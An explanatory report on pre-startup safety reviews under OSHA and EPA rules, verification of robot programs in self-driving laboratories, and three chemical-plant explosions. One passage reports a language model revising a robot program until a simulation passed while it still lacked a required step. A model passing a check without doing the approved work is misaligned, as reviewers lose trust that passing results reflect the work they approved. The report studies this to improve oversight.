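# Pre-startup safety reviews, dry runs and simulation as a second check before physical execution

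## From an approved plan to a physical run

A second check is any check made after reviewers approve a plan and before, or at the moment of, its physical execution. US law has required chemical plants to carry one out since the 1990s, and laboratories that work with robots are developing several of their own. In both settings, reviewers approve a description, such as a drawing, a procedure or a list of steps with quantities. Engineers, technicians and software then turn it into pipework or machine instructions. Each conversion can introduce drift, which is any difference between what the reviewers approved and what runs.

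Chemical plants check changes in two procedures. In the first, management of change, the plant reviews and authorises a proposed change while it still exists only on paper. OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the US workplace-safety rule for plants that hold large amounts of dangerous material, requires this for all changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures except replacements that satisfy the existing design specification.

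The pre-startup safety review comes after the plant has built the change and before hazardous material enters. It checks that the plant matches the approved design and is ready to run. Suppose a plant authorises a new relief valve and a contractor fits one with the wrong pressure setting. The paperwork would still be in order, so someone has to inspect the valve itself to find the mistake.

Laboratories divide the same job among several checks. A dry run is a physical rehearsal on real or mock equipment, without hazardous or valuable material. A simulated run executes the robot's program against a software model instead of the machines. A model that represents one particular laboratory and stays up to date with its real state is called a digital twin. Google's laboratory system VERID uses one. According to *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026), the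 twin tracks the position and contents of every item on the robot's work surface, down to single wells and pipette tips, and every block of commands must pass a simulation before it goes to a machine. Other checks confirm that a precondition, such as "the door is open", holds just before a device carries out each command. A laboratory can also compare the program it is about to run with the approved plan, which contains the steps, quantities and limits that the reviewers accepted.

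### Self-driving laboratories and who writes their programs

That comparison matters more as people write fewer of the programs themselves. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving laboratory as one where a predictive model proposes experiments, robots run them, and the results update the model, ideally with no person in the loop. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports on one such laboratory, the A-Lab at Berkeley, where robots grind, bake and scan powders through the night. A jammed rack or a spilled sample halts the work and a graduate student gets an alert, but the run continues if a volume is wrong.

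Turning an experiment into robot instructions could once take weeks at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, according to its *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026), because the scientist understood the experiment, the engineer understood the robot, and their knowledge did not necessarily overlap. Language models, the AI systems that generate text and code, now do much of this translation. Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2025) built AutoLabs, a group of language-model agents that converts plain requests into executable protocols for a liquid handler, a robot that pipettes. R&D World reports that the final version's instructions loaded every time for four of five test experiments, with occasional problems on the fifth, but the physical robot could fully execute only two of the five.

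Newer systems produce more than the protocol. In *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents built the digital twin, the device interfaces, the robot's skills and the workflow for a 96-well synthesis of quantum dots (tiny light-emitting crystals). Researchers set the goals and approved the plans, but a good deal of machine-written material came between their approval and the physical run.

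### Five stages of a plate experiment

One experiment in *PRISM* (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026) is small enough to follow in full. PRISM is a system from Argonne National Laboratory in which language models plan an experiment and write the robot program for it. The experiment is a polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA through repeated heating and cooling while a dye glows more brightly as copies accumulate. A liquid handler pipettes the ingredients into a plate, a plastic tray of small wells. A robot arm then carries the plate to a sealer, a thermocycler that heats and cools it, a peeler that removes the seal, and a reader that measures the glow. Two test wells receive the template, which is the DNA to be copied, and two control wells receive none and should stay dark.

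| Stage | What it contains in the plate experiment |
|---|---|
| Written protocol | The reagent maker's instructions and the researcher's goal, in ordinary English |
| Structured steps | One line per transfer: volume, reagent, source well, destination well, mixing, what to do with the tip |
| Robot program | A file of 18 commands in a fixed order |
| Device commands | Each instruction in the form that one machine accepts |
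| Physical effect | 40 microlitres (µL) of mixed liquid in each well, sealed, heat-cycled, peeled and read |

Each stage adds details that the previous one left open. The structured steps specify the quantities. A test well gets 20 µL of a ready-made enzyme mix, 5 µL of water, 5 µL of each of two primers (short pieces of DNA that mark where copying starts) and 5 µL of template. A control well gets extra water instead of template, so its total is also 40 µL.

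The robot program adds many more steps. "Seal the plate" is one instruction in English, but the arm has to move the plate to an exchange position and then to the sealer before sealing can start. The thermocycler has to open, close and open again. Of the 18 commands in the correct program, only five are steps a biologist would recognise as the experiment: pipette, seal, heat-cycle, peel and read. Seven move the plate, and six open or close a device. A faithful program is therefore much longer than its plan, and nobody can check it by comparing the two line by line. The pipetting is a single command that starts the liquid handler's own program, so someone who reads only the 18 commands may not see any of the volumes.

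The hardware carries out the program as a series of motions. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, breaks down an instruction to transfer 10 µL from one vessel to another. The pipette advances along three axes in turn and withdraws along them in reverse, and every movement has its own speed profile, acceleration limit and position bounds. The English instruction contains none of those numbers, so somebody has to write them down or build them into the hardware.

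How much of this chain an approval covers depends on when it is given. In PRISM, a researcher reads the final program after it has passed simulation. Osprey, a control framework that *Safe-SDL* describes, has a human approve the plan before any contact with hardware. If a person approves only the English protocol, four conversions go unreviewed.

### Four kinds of drift

A translation error occurs when a step changes or disappears between one stage and the next. Hsu and colleagues gave six language models from 2025 a sound set of English steps and asked each to write the robot program. Five left out the commands to open the thermocycler and the plate reader, so the arm would have pushed a plate against a closed device. The models may have missed this because most of the other machines in the workflow don't need to be opened. The sixth model, GPT-5, wrote a correct program on its first attempt,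 and the models date from 2025, so this mistake has probably become rarer.

A robot program can be edited after reviewers have approved it. Suppose they accept the plate experiment, and the next morning someone remembers a faint signal from an earlier run and changes the template volume in the program from 5 µL to 10 µL. The file is still valid, and the wells, which hold about 100 µL, do not overflow. But each test well now contains 45 µL, and the enzyme mix, which is supplied at double strength to make up half the reaction volume, falls to about 89% of its intended concentration. The approved document still gives 5 µL. This example is invented, but such edits are possible. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026), which announces a shared specification for AI agents that operate laboratory devices, lists among its benefits that agents can "update parameters in real time".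 Repairs can also change a program. When a simulation rejects a file, PRISM sends the error message back to the language model, which rewrites it. Hsu and colleagues keep a human review at the end partly in case a repair has made the experiment scientifically unsound.

Even when the program hasn't changed, the objects it acts on may have. Operators usually load the liquid handler's work surface, the deck, by hand. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (Qiu, Kamrany and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual mistakes: a plate in the wrong slot, the wrong rack of tips, a missing reservoir, or a piece of labware that has shifted. The results range from collisions to transfers of the wrong liquid. In the plate experiment, all the reagents are in the first four columns of a twelve-column plate. If the operator puts that plate in the right slot but rotated by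 180 degrees, the filled wells end up where the program expects columns nine to twelve, and the pipette goes to an empty well every time. Conditions can also change during a run, between the software sending a command and the device finishing it.

An execution fault occurs when the program and deck are correct but the machine fails to do what the command specifies. For example, a pipette may go to the template well to draw 5 µL and take in air instead. The Opentrons OT-2, the liquid handler that PRISM uses, cannot detect this. Setty and colleagues explain that it has no liquid-level detection and does not monitor what the tip takes in or dispenses, while machines costing $100,000 to $300,000 track the pressure in each pipetting channel. The OT-2's log therefore shows a completed transfer. The test well has no template in it and stays as dark as a control, so a researcher could reasonably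 conclude that the sample lacked the target DNA. In a self-driving laboratory, the false result also goes into the model used to choose the next experiment.

These faults show up in different places, which limits what any one check can catch. Carefully comparing the program with the plan can reveal a missing "open" command or an altered volume. But when a plate is rotated or a tip is full of air, the program that ran is still identical to the one the reviewers accepted, so only observing the deck or the liquid will reveal the problem.

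### Whether a run is safe, and whether it is the approved run

It is easy to confuse whether a run is safe, meaning that it will not injure anyone or damage equipment, with whether it is the run that the reviewers approved. The two questions often have the same answer. For example, a program that drives a plate into a closed thermocycler is neither safe nor the run they approved.

In the PRISM tests, one program passed simulation even though it did not match the approved plan. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the six models, revised its program until the simulation found no more errors. The program was safe to run, since every movement was possible and nothing collided. But it had no "peel" command, so the plate reader would have measured a plate with the seal still on, and the results would have been worthless. A researcher noticed the gap and told the model, which then added the step.

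A program can also follow its plan faithfully and fail because the plan is flawed. In the same work, Hsu and colleagues deliberately wrote a plan that took two plates through the workflow one after the other and left both in a plate reader with room for one. The steps read sensibly in English, but a program that followed them would have made the arm try to put a plate where another already stood. Some flaws do no physical harm and go unnoticed for longer. Setty and colleagues collected 11 supposedly correct programs for the OT-2 from the manufacturer's own tutorials and protocol library, and found that two of them reused pipette tips in a way that can contaminate samples. A laboratory that approved one of those two programs and ran it exactly as written could still get bad data.

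So a check that is useful for one question can be nearly useless for the other. A comparison with the plan would have caught the missing peel step at once but passed the two-plate program. The physics simulation did not catch the missing peel step, but it would have stopped the second plate.

Under OSHA's rule, a single review checks both that a chemical plant matches what was approved and that it is safe. The review must confirm that construction and equipment are "in accordance with design specifications" and that the operating and emergency procedures are adequate. The two checks are connected because the people who judged the hazards were looking at one particular version of the plant. If the contractor builds something else, it may be just as safe, or safer, but nobody has examined it yet.

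## How a pre-startup safety review works

In the US, OSHA specifies when an employer must carry out a pre-startup safety review and lists four things to confirm before any highly hazardous chemical enters the process (29 CFR 1910.119, paragraph (i)). It lets each plant decide how to carry out the review.

### What triggers a review

Every new facility needs a review. A modified facility needs one only if the work is "significant enough" to alter its process safety information, which is the file an employer compiles on a process before studying its hazards. The file describes the chemicals' dangers and the process technology, including the largest intended inventory and the safe limits for temperature, pressure, flow and composition. For the equipment, it covers construction materials, piping and instrument diagrams, the design basis of the relief system, and safety systems such as interlocks,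 which automatically stop or block an operation when conditions are unsafe.

Whether a plant needs a review therefore depends on whether a document has to change. Changing a relief valve's set pressure alters the relief system's design, so the plant must review the change before startup. Replacing a worn valve with one of the same specification, which OSHA calls a replacement in kind, requires no review.

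OSHA gave its reasons in *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), the notice that introduced the final rule. A few commenters had objected to reviewing every modified facility, however minor the modification, and suggested adding the word "significant". OSHA replied that it had never meant to cover slight modifications. It added the word but kept the link to process safety information so that employers would not have to guess what "significant" means. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, in which Congress ordered OSHA to write the rule, had used broader language, calling for pre-startup reviews of "all newly installed or modified equipment".

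Under OSHA's narrower test, some changes need approval but no pre-startup review. Operating procedures, for example, are not part of process safety information. If a plant reverses two steps in its procedure for filling a reactor, the change must go through management of change, but paragraph (i) does not require a review before startup. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, the advice attached to the rule, counts "computer program revisions" as equipment changes. A revision that alters an interlock changes the information on a safety system and should trigger a review, while one that only reorders routine steps may not.

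### The four confirmations

Before hazardous chemicals enter, the review must confirm that:

1. construction and equipment match the design specifications;
2. safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place and adequate;
3. a new facility has had a process hazard analysis (a structured study of what could go wrong) and the employer has resolved or implemented its recommendations, or a modified facility meets the requirements for management of change;
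4. every employee involved in operating the process has completed training.

Nobody objected to the first two when OSHA proposed them, but some commenters could not tell from the third whether a modified facility needed a new hazard analysis. OSHA clarified that it did not, because management of change would cover whatever had to happen before startup. Others argued that a plant should not have to carry out every recommendation before it starts. OSHA agreed that an employer may not need to complete them all before startup, though it must address or resolve each one.

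Reviewers can check much of this list in an office, where the training records, the hazard analysis and the change approval are kept. They have to look at the equipment itself to check the first item.

### EPA's parallel rule and its status in 2026

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has almost the same requirement in its Risk Management Program, which also protects people outside the plant. Section 68.77 of title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) has the same trigger and four confirmations, but refers to "stationary sources" instead of facilities and "regulated substances" instead of highly hazardous chemicals. The confirmations are unchanged in FindLaw's *Pre-startup review*, which gives the text as of January 2025. Companies have told the agencies that they find the overlap between the two programs confusing, according to OSHA's *Process Safety Management and Risk Management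 Plan Regulatory Requirements*, but a single pre-startup review should satisfy both.

EPA is now rewriting other parts of its programme. *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), which EPA published on 24 February, proposes revising amendments made in 2024, including provisions on safer technology, third-party audits, employee participation, natural hazards and power loss. EPA took comments until 11 May, according to its status page, *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule*, which still described the revisions as a proposal in August. In *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year and described one aim as closer alignment with OSHA's standard. EPA's pre-startup provision, section 68.77, already matches OSHA's, so there is little reason to expect it to change.

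### Reviewing one added valve

Neither agency prescribes a sequence of steps, but most reviews follow a similar order. An invented example of a small plant change shows what each step adds. A vessel has a relief valve that opens at 10 bar to keep it from bursting. Mechanics have to remove the relief valve for testing, and the plant must currently empty the vessel first. An engineer proposes adding a hand-operated valve between the vessel and the relief valve. Operators could then shut off the vessel's feed and heating while mechanics close off the line and remove the relief valve, without emptying the vessel. If someone later leaves the hand-operated valve closed during normal operation, the vessel has no protection. OSHA's *29 CFR 1910.119, Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (1994) instructs the agency's inspectors to ask engineers about this hazard.

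The people who approve the change can settle much of it on paper. A relief valve may work badly if the fluid loses too much pressure on the way to it, and designers commonly limit that loss to 3% of the pressure at which the relief valve opens, here 0.3 bar. Suppose the existing pipe loses 0.15 bar. Adding a valve with a full-width opening would raise the loss by 0.05 bar to 0.20 bar, which is within the limit, so the approvers specify that model. They also require a lock that holds the added valve open, an alarm that sounds if it leaves the open position, a revised diagram, a revised procedure and training for the operators. If the proposal had been to push more material through the vessel, OSHA's archived inspection questions would have called for them to consider the entire relief system, including the discharge lines and the flare.

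The review starts with the approved change file. According to OSHA's guidelines, a typical form includes the purpose of the change, its technical basis, safety considerations, the documents that need updating, a pre-startup inspection, a time limit if the change is temporary, and the approvals. The reviewers need the final version and any conditions the approvers added. If they inspect the vessel using an early draft that doesn't mention the lock, they will not realize that the valve is missing one.

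#### The walk-down

Next, the team does a walk-down, taking the drawings into the plant and comparing them with the equipment item by item. For the added valve, the reviewers follow the pipe from the vessel to the relief valve and on to the point of discharge, marking off each component as they reach it. The same guidelines recommend checking gaskets, bolts, valves and welding rods in the field, and details such as the torque on the bolts that hold a rupture disc, a thin plate designed to burst at a set pressure.

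| What the approved file contains | What the team finds at the vessel |
|---|---|
| A full-width valve, with a total pressure loss of 0.20 bar | The nameplate belongs to a narrower model that adds 0.20 bar by itself, for a total of 0.35 bar |
| A lock that holds the valve open | The valve is closed and the lock is still in its packaging |
| A certificate for the pressure test of the new joints | The metal plate that blocked the pipe during the test is still in place |
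| Nothing about which way the valve points | The stem points straight up, so the gate inside could break off, drop and block the line |

The approvers could not have found the first three faults, because contractors introduced them after the approval. The fourth concerned something the approvers had never decided. A piping and instrument diagram shows how components connect but not which way they face, so the contractor chose the orientation.

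What the review catches also depends on which drawing the team uses. After construction, a plant usually produces "as-built" drawings that record what the contractor installed. If the drafter copied the narrower valve into the as-built drawing, the drawing would match the equipment even though both differed from the approved design. In its directive for refinery inspections, OSHA suggests comparing the piping with both as-built drawings and isometrics, which show a pipe run in three dimensions. This comparison can catch unapproved changes only if one of the drawings shows the approved design.

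#### Tests, procedures and training

Finding an alarm where the drawing shows it does not prove that it works. To test the alarm for the added valve, one person can close the valve by hand while a colleague in the control room watches for the alarm. Testing only the switch on the valve would miss a wire that leads to the wrong alarm. The person at the valve then has to reopen it and lock it, because the test leaves the valve closed, which the lock is meant to prevent. Paragraph (i) of OSHA's rule does not mention live tests, but another part requires inspections and tests of relief devices, shutdown systems, alarms and interlocks. Some plants also run water through new equipment before startup.

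Reviewers then check the procedures, preferably with an operator who will use them. A procedure is in place if operators can reach the current version, and adequate if they can follow it safely. An operator standing at the vessel will notice if the procedure refers to valve 12 but the new valve is tagged 21, while someone reading at a desk probably won't. OSHA's guidelines call for a full evaluation of both the initial startup procedure and the normal operating procedure, since heating a unit up, for instance, involves different settings from running it hot. Training has to cover each employee involved in operating the process, including the night shift and anyone who was on leave during the class.

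#### Sorting the open items

By this stage the team has a list of faults and must decide which block startup. The four confirmations are enough to decide most cases. A closed valve, a missing lock, a plate in the line or the wrong model of valve means the equipment does not match its design, so the plant can't start. Faded paint on a handrail can wait if someone takes responsibility for it and sets a date.

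Other items are harder to classify. The team may want to start up now and have the drawing office revise the diagram next month. OSHA's refinery directive lists that as a possible violation, because a plant has to update its process safety information before hazardous chemicals enter a modified process. Someone may also suggest keeping the narrower valve, since it exceeds the limit by only 0.05 bar. That might be safe, but it would be a new design and should go back through management of change. If the reviewers accepted it on the spot, they would be approving a change that nobody had analysed.

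OSHA's rule requires employers to correct equipment deficiencies before further use, or "in a safe and timely manner" if they take the steps necessary to assure safe operation in the meantime. OSHA had first proposed requiring correction before further use in every case. Companies, including Amoco, objected that shutdowns and startups are dangerous, so an immediate stop could add to the risk. That argument is good for a plant that is already running but much weaker before startup, when the equipment is idle and a repair mostly causes delay.

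In the last step, someone signs the review, usually a person with the authority to delay the startup. The signature applies to the plant's condition at the time of the walk-down, and a mechanic can close a valve an hour later. Careful operators therefore check the most important valves again just before letting the chemicals in.

### Who reviews and what they record

Paragraph (i) does not specify who must conduct the review, or require a team or a signature. Elsewhere in the same rule, OSHA requires much more. A process hazard analysis needs a team with expertise in engineering and operations, including at least one employee who knows the particular process and one member who knows the method of analysis. An equipment inspection needs a record of the date, the inspector's name, the serial number, the work done and the result. The pre-startup provision would allow the engineer who designed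 the added valve to review it alone and write nothing down. EPA's version has the same omissions.

A plant without records would struggle to defend its review in an inspection. Under OSHA's refinery directive, inspectors take the most recent review that involved a modification, pick one modified piece of equipment and check whether the employer determined that it met its specifications. OSHA sets goals here rather than methods, so the employer "must be able to show" how it made that determination. Inspectors also choose five piping circuits at random and ask for evidence that the installation followed the design. OSHA's 1994 instruction also calls for interviews with operators, maintenance workers and engineers about whether the equipment matched its design before chemicals entered it.

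Few plants face that level of scrutiny, however. OSHA acknowledged in the same instruction that its most thorough process-safety inspections take so many resources that it could do only a limited number each year. It had each region choose five candidates from its list. Most reviews therefore depend on the plant's own standards.

### Restarting after ordinary maintenance

Plants periodically shut down a unit for a turnaround, in which workers open, clean, repair and close its equipment. Paragraph (i) covers only new or modified facilities, so it does not require a review before the restart if nobody has modified the unit. Yet most of what went wrong with the added valve could happen here too. Mechanics close valves and insert plates during a turnaround, and they can forget to reopen the valves or remove the plates.

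What looks like a replacement in kind can also be a modification that nobody noticed. OSHA's refinery directive gives an example among the factors that contribute to accidents: workers replaced a three-inch reactor line without testing the metal, and the new pipe, which was made of the wrong material, soon failed. The job would have been recorded as an ordinary replacement, so no review would have followed.

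OSHA (2019) touches on this question in a letter about whether a long shutdown postpones the hazard analysis that employers must update every five years. A shutdown does not postpone it, although a plant that has removed its hazardous chemicals can wait until just before it brings them back. OSHA warns that extended shutdowns can create hazards that the original analysis did not identify. Before restarting, the employer must put changes through management of change, update documents and procedures as necessary, consider whether staff need more training, review past incidents and audits, and perform a pre-startup safety review. But the item on the safety review still refers to "the modified facilities", and such letters cannot create new obligations, so an employer that restarts an unmodified unit could reasonably read the letter as leaving the rule unchanged.

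OSHA covers part of the gap by requiring both written procedures for startup after a turnaround or an emergency shutdown and checks that equipment is properly installed. But the rule doesn't require anyone to confirm all of this together at a single point before the chemicals enter. EPA (2021) issued an alert about accidents during startup and other nonroutine operations and urged facilities to take extra care. A plant can close the gap by requiring a review after every turnaround, which costs little compared with the turnaround itself.

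### Why most laboratories fall outside both rules

OSHA's rule applies to processes that involve a listed chemical at or above its threshold quantity, or 10,000 pounds (about 4,500 kg) or more of flammable gas or liquid in one location, with some exceptions. Ten thousand pounds of acetone, a common laboratory solvent, is roughly 5,700 litres, or more than 1,400 four-litre bottles. The plate experiment in PRISM, with 40 µL in each well, is far below these thresholds.

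EPA also has thresholds, but it treats laboratories more leniently. Under section 68.115 of its rule, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a site does not have to count toward them any substances that a laboratory uses under the supervision of a technically qualified person. This exclusion does not cover pilot plants or specialty chemical production, so a company could come under the rule when it scales up a robot's discovery.

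A typical robotic laboratory can therefore approve a plan and run it without a pre-startup review under either rule. If it adopts a review voluntarily, it has to choose its own trigger, because it probably has no process safety information file. Copying OSHA's trigger closely would also miss most of the laboratory's changes, which are to volumes, sample positions and the order of steps, because paragraph (i) leaves out changes to procedures.

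## What accident investigations found about skipped and weak reviews

A pre-startup safety review can fail in three ways. The plant may skip it, someone may fill in the form without checking whether the answers are true, or the plant may restart after work that doesn't trigger the rule's review requirement. Explosions at three American chemical plants, in 2008, 2013 and 2023, illustrate these failures in detail, but they are much weaker evidence of how often reviews fail or how many accidents good reviews prevent.

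### Bayer CropScience, 2008: a checklist with wrong answers

On the night of 28 August 2008, a vessel exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia. Two employees died, and local authorities advised more than 40,000 people to stay indoors. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the independent federal agency that investigates such accidents, wrote in its final report, *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), that Bayer was restarting the unit for the first time since replacing the vessel and the computer system that controlled the process.

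The unit made methomyl, an insecticide, and the vessel used heat to break down the methomyl left in the waste solvent. The breakdown releases gas and heat, so it has to happen a little at a time. Operators were supposed to fill the vessel to about 30% with clean solvent, circulate the solvent and heat it to 135°C before letting any waste in, so that the methomyl would break down as it arrived. In a cold, empty vessel the methomyl would accumulate, and once it began to react, the reaction could run away. Interlocks kept the feed valve shut until the solvent was hot and circulating.

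The unit already had several faults when the restart began. Workers had left a valve out of a line that was meant to drip solvent into the process, so solvent flowed in continuously. A broken valve cut off the cooling water to a condenser. These faults upset the solvent mixture so badly that the methomyl stayed dissolved instead of forming crystals. When operators opened a centrifuge and found no crystals, they concluded that the unit had not made any methomyl yet. In fact, the methomyl had passed into the waste, at a concentration of up to 40% instead of the usual 22%. Four laboratory samples showed signs of the problem, but the staff were busy with other faults and did not look at the results.

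At about 4 a.m. on the 28th, an operator opened the feed valve by hand and began running waste into the nearly empty vessel. Nobody had filled it with solvent or heated it. Operators had bypassed the temperature interlock, as some of them usually did because the heater never quite reached the required temperature, and programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed too. The night shift did not tell the day shift that the vessel was filling. That evening the temperature began to rise. The heater's steam valve was closed and the heat was coming from the methomyl, but the operator at the controls thought the heater was working. When the pressure alarm sounded, two operators went out to check for a blocked vent. The vessel burst about eight minutes later.

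Bayer had held startup reviews for both the new vessel and the new control system. The vessel's review was an eight-page checklist. The reviewers ticked "yes" for adequate operating procedures, although the operators were using an unapproved draft from the previous November that did not explain how to run the unit with the new control system. In the control system's review, they marked equipment checks as complete when they were not, and missed both the absent valve and the broken one. They did notice that nobody had arranged enough technical support for the startup, and named two people to deal with it, but set no deadline. On the night of the explosion, the unit's technical adviser had already gone home.

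Staff told investigators that the limited review work had not directly involved operators. This was a serious omission, because an operator could have told the reviewers that the heater was inadequate and that people bypassed an interlock to work around the problem.

The plant's procedure also called for a physical check, a run with solvent alone before any methomyl entered the vessel. Bayer needed this run partly to test the instruments and sequences in the new control system. The staff skipped it for this vessel, and nobody could tell investigators who had decided to go ahead. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that either the solvent run or a formal check of valve positions should have revealed the closed steam valve. During a solvent run, the vessel would have stayed cool, giving staff a reason to investigate.

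A better review might still not have prevented the explosion. The investigators considered the bypassed interlocks the most important lost protection, and an inspection the week before can't stop someone from bypassing an interlock later. But a thorough review might have uncovered that supervisors commonly left themselves logged in so that operators could bypass troublesome safeguards during startup. After a fatal explosion in the same unit in 1993, under a previous owner, investigators had already recommended better procedures for bypassing interlocks.

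### Williams Geismar, 2013: a review held before the approval

At the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, a closed valve could separate a vessel from its relief valve. Two heat exchangers called reboilers heated a column that separated propylene from propane. Hot water ran through the tubes of each reboiler and boiled the liquid propane around them. In the original design, both reboilers were always open to the column, so the relief valve on top of the column protected them too. But the tubes gradually fouled, and cleaning them meant stopping the column. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016), Williams added valves in 2001 so that one reboiler could run while the other was shut off. Closing those valves also cut the idle reboiler off from the column's relief valve.

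By June 2013, Reboiler B had been on standby for 16 months. According to records, it was full of nitrogen, but liquid propane had entered through a leaking valve, a valve opened by mistake or some other route, and the vessel had no pressure gauge that would have shown this. On June 13, the hot-water flow through the other reboiler was dropping, and an operations supervisor went to find out why. At 8:33 a.m. the supervisor probably opened the hot-water valves on Reboiler B. The propane warmed and expanded until it filled the vessel. About three minutes later the steel shell, rated for a maximum working pressure of about 21 bar, burst at between 46 and 84 bar. The supervisor and another employee died, and 167 people reported injuries, nearly all of them contractors working on an expansion of the plant.

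Williams had had 12 years in which to discover that the reboiler was unprotected.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2001 | Williams holds the startup review for the new valves while the unit is shut down |
| 20 February 2001 | The shutdown ends |
| 2 March 2001 | Williams begins the management of change for the valves |
| 6 April 2001 | Williams approves the change |
| 2006 | A hazard analysis team recommends locking open at least one valve on each reboiler |
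| 2008 | A contractor's engineer warns Williams that the reboilers lack protection from overpressure |
| January 2010 | Williams marks the 2006 recommendation "complete", with a valve locked open only on the running reboiler |
| 2011 | The next hazard analysis lists valves on both reboilers as locked open |
| May 2012 | A records coordinator decides to note on the diagram that only the running reboiler has a locked valve |

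A startup review is supposed to compare the plant with an approved design. Williams had no approved design for the valves on 1 February 2001, and it did not approve one until about six weeks after the shutdown ended.

The reviewers also left important parts of their 21-question form blank, and management approved it anyway. They did not answer the questions about whether a hazard analysis had been completed, whether operators had been trained, or whether the valves leading to relief devices were sealed open. The last question described the hazard that Williams had just created. They answered "yes" to the question about procedures for new equipment, but the plant had only a generic reboiler procedure from 1996. That procedure applied to reboilers with the process fluid inside the tubes, whereas the propane in these reboilers was outside them.

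The change approval was also flawed. Staff from six departments worked through a checklist and indicated that the valves did not need to be sealed open and that the change did not need a hazard analysis. So even if Williams had followed the right order, a careful comparison of the plant with the approved design might have passed the reboilers, because the valves were unsealed in both.

The 2006 recommendation created a second opportunity to catch the problem. The team had asked for a car seal, a device that locks a valve in position, on at least one valve for each reboiler. This time, comparing Reboiler B with the recommendation would have revealed closed valves and no seal. But Williams carried out neither a management of change nor a startup review for the seals, although the U.S. Chemical Safety Board says federal rules and company policy required both. The Board thinks Williams likely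 did no management of change because key operations staff did not know they needed one.

The person leading the 2006 analysis wrongly believed that both reboilers ran at the same time. Sealing an idle reboiler open to the process would have been unusual, so whoever sealed only the running one may have thought that was what the team meant. A review would have revealed the misunderstanding.

Over time, staff changed the paperwork to match the error. The 2011 team relied on the company's tracking system and did not check the valves in the field. It noticed that the diagram showed no seals and asked for an update. The records coordinator consulted the plant's list of seals, which covered only the reboiler in service, and had the diagram changed to match. This made the diagram more accurate, but it also made it look as if the other vessel was meant to be unprotected.

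Even with a proper review, the car seals would have been a fairly weak safeguard. Industry guidance cited in the case study assumes that a relief valve works 99% of the time when needed, and a car seal only 90%. After the explosion, Williams fitted a relief valve to each reboiler.

### Dow Plaquemine, 2023: a restart outside the trigger

Bayer and Williams had both modified their equipment, so the federal rule applied. The trouble at Dow's plant in Plaquemine, Louisiana, began with cleaning and inspection. In May 2023 Dow shut down a unit that makes ethylene oxide, a toxic chemical whose vapour can explode even without air. Contractors entered a drum nearly five metres long and worked by portable lights with magnetic bases. On 28 May two operators certified that the drum was free of debris, and workers bolted it shut with at least three of the lights still inside.

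The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosions, Fires, and Toxic Ethylene Oxide Release at Dow Louisiana Operations* describes what happened after the restart. Ethylene oxide broke the lights down, and pieces of metal drifted into the pumps and pipework. On 14 July excessive vibration shut down a pump. An operator found what looked like a scrap of insulation on the sensor's wiring, presumed it was the cause and restarted the pump. A piece of metal later punctured a rupture disc that protected a cooler. The pipe behind the disc should have contained nitrogen, which would have kept ethylene oxide from igniting, but the nitrogen had leaked out after maintenance in 2020 and air had replaced it. The ethylene oxide caught fire in the pipe. The flame travelled about 15 metres to a relief valve and through it into the drum, which exploded. Dow reported no injuries, a release of about 14 tonnes of ethylene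 oxide and $43 million in damage.

Dow could have found the lights by counting them. Workers failed to return five of the lights they had checked out for the shutdown, along with some radios, gas detectors and a fire extinguisher. But Dow tracked equipment for the whole unit rather than for each vessel, so a missing light could have been anywhere. Someone could also have made a final inspection of the drum by climbing inside or using a mirror or small camera. Instead, the operators shone a flashlight through the manway, the opening workers use to get in and out. "I only can see what the man[way] allow[s] me to," one of them told investigators. They could easily have missed a light that was switched off and stuck to the wall.

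Federal rules probably did not require a better check. OSHA's process safety rule covered the unit, but cleaning and inspecting a drum does not change its design information, so this work alone probably did not trigger a pre-startup safety review. The investigators did not address whether one was required, and other work during the same shutdown may have required one. The plant also decides much of what goes into its written procedures for restarting after a turnaround.

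Industry guidance had a similar gap. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the main American standards on confined spaces cover how to enter a vessel safely but not how to make sure it is empty afterwards. The American Petroleum Institute's standard for petroleum storage tanks does require a qualified person to verify that all tools are out before anyone closes a tank. In its report, released on 26 February, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2026) recommended that two standards bodies fill the gap.

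A conventional pre-startup review might have missed the lights anyway, because they can't be seen from outside a closed drum. The useful time to check was before workers bolted the manway shut, which may be weeks before the chemicals enter. Dow has since changed its procedure to require a final inspection from inside vessels that hold its most dangerous chemicals. Where a full inspection isn't possible, someone must account for every worker, tool and piece of material.

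Inadequate paperwork also contributed to Dow's accident. Operators signed the company's closure form, but it didn't explain how to establish that a vessel was clean. A broader trigger would not have helped much if it had only produced another form like that one.

### Different failures need different remedies

A plant that sometimes forgets to hold reviews can require one before the next step. Williams's tracking system accepted a safety recommendation as complete without any record that someone had inspected the valves. A system that required a named person to file an inspection before the item could be closed could have exposed the missing seal.

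That remedy would have done little for Bayer, which already had completed forms. Reviewers there needed to record facts that they could get only by looking at or testing the equipment, such as a valve's tag number and position, a photograph or the result of an alarm test. Inventing readings takes much more effort than ticking "yes". Plants also need someone who will reject an incomplete form like the one at Williams, where anyone who read it could see the blanks.

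The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's detailed analysis describes reviews at Bayer that contained wrong answers and unfinished items. Its list of causes, however, states that Bayer "did not apply" standard review practices to the control system, which could be read to mean that no review took place. A company that read only the list might respond by requiring a form that Bayer already had.

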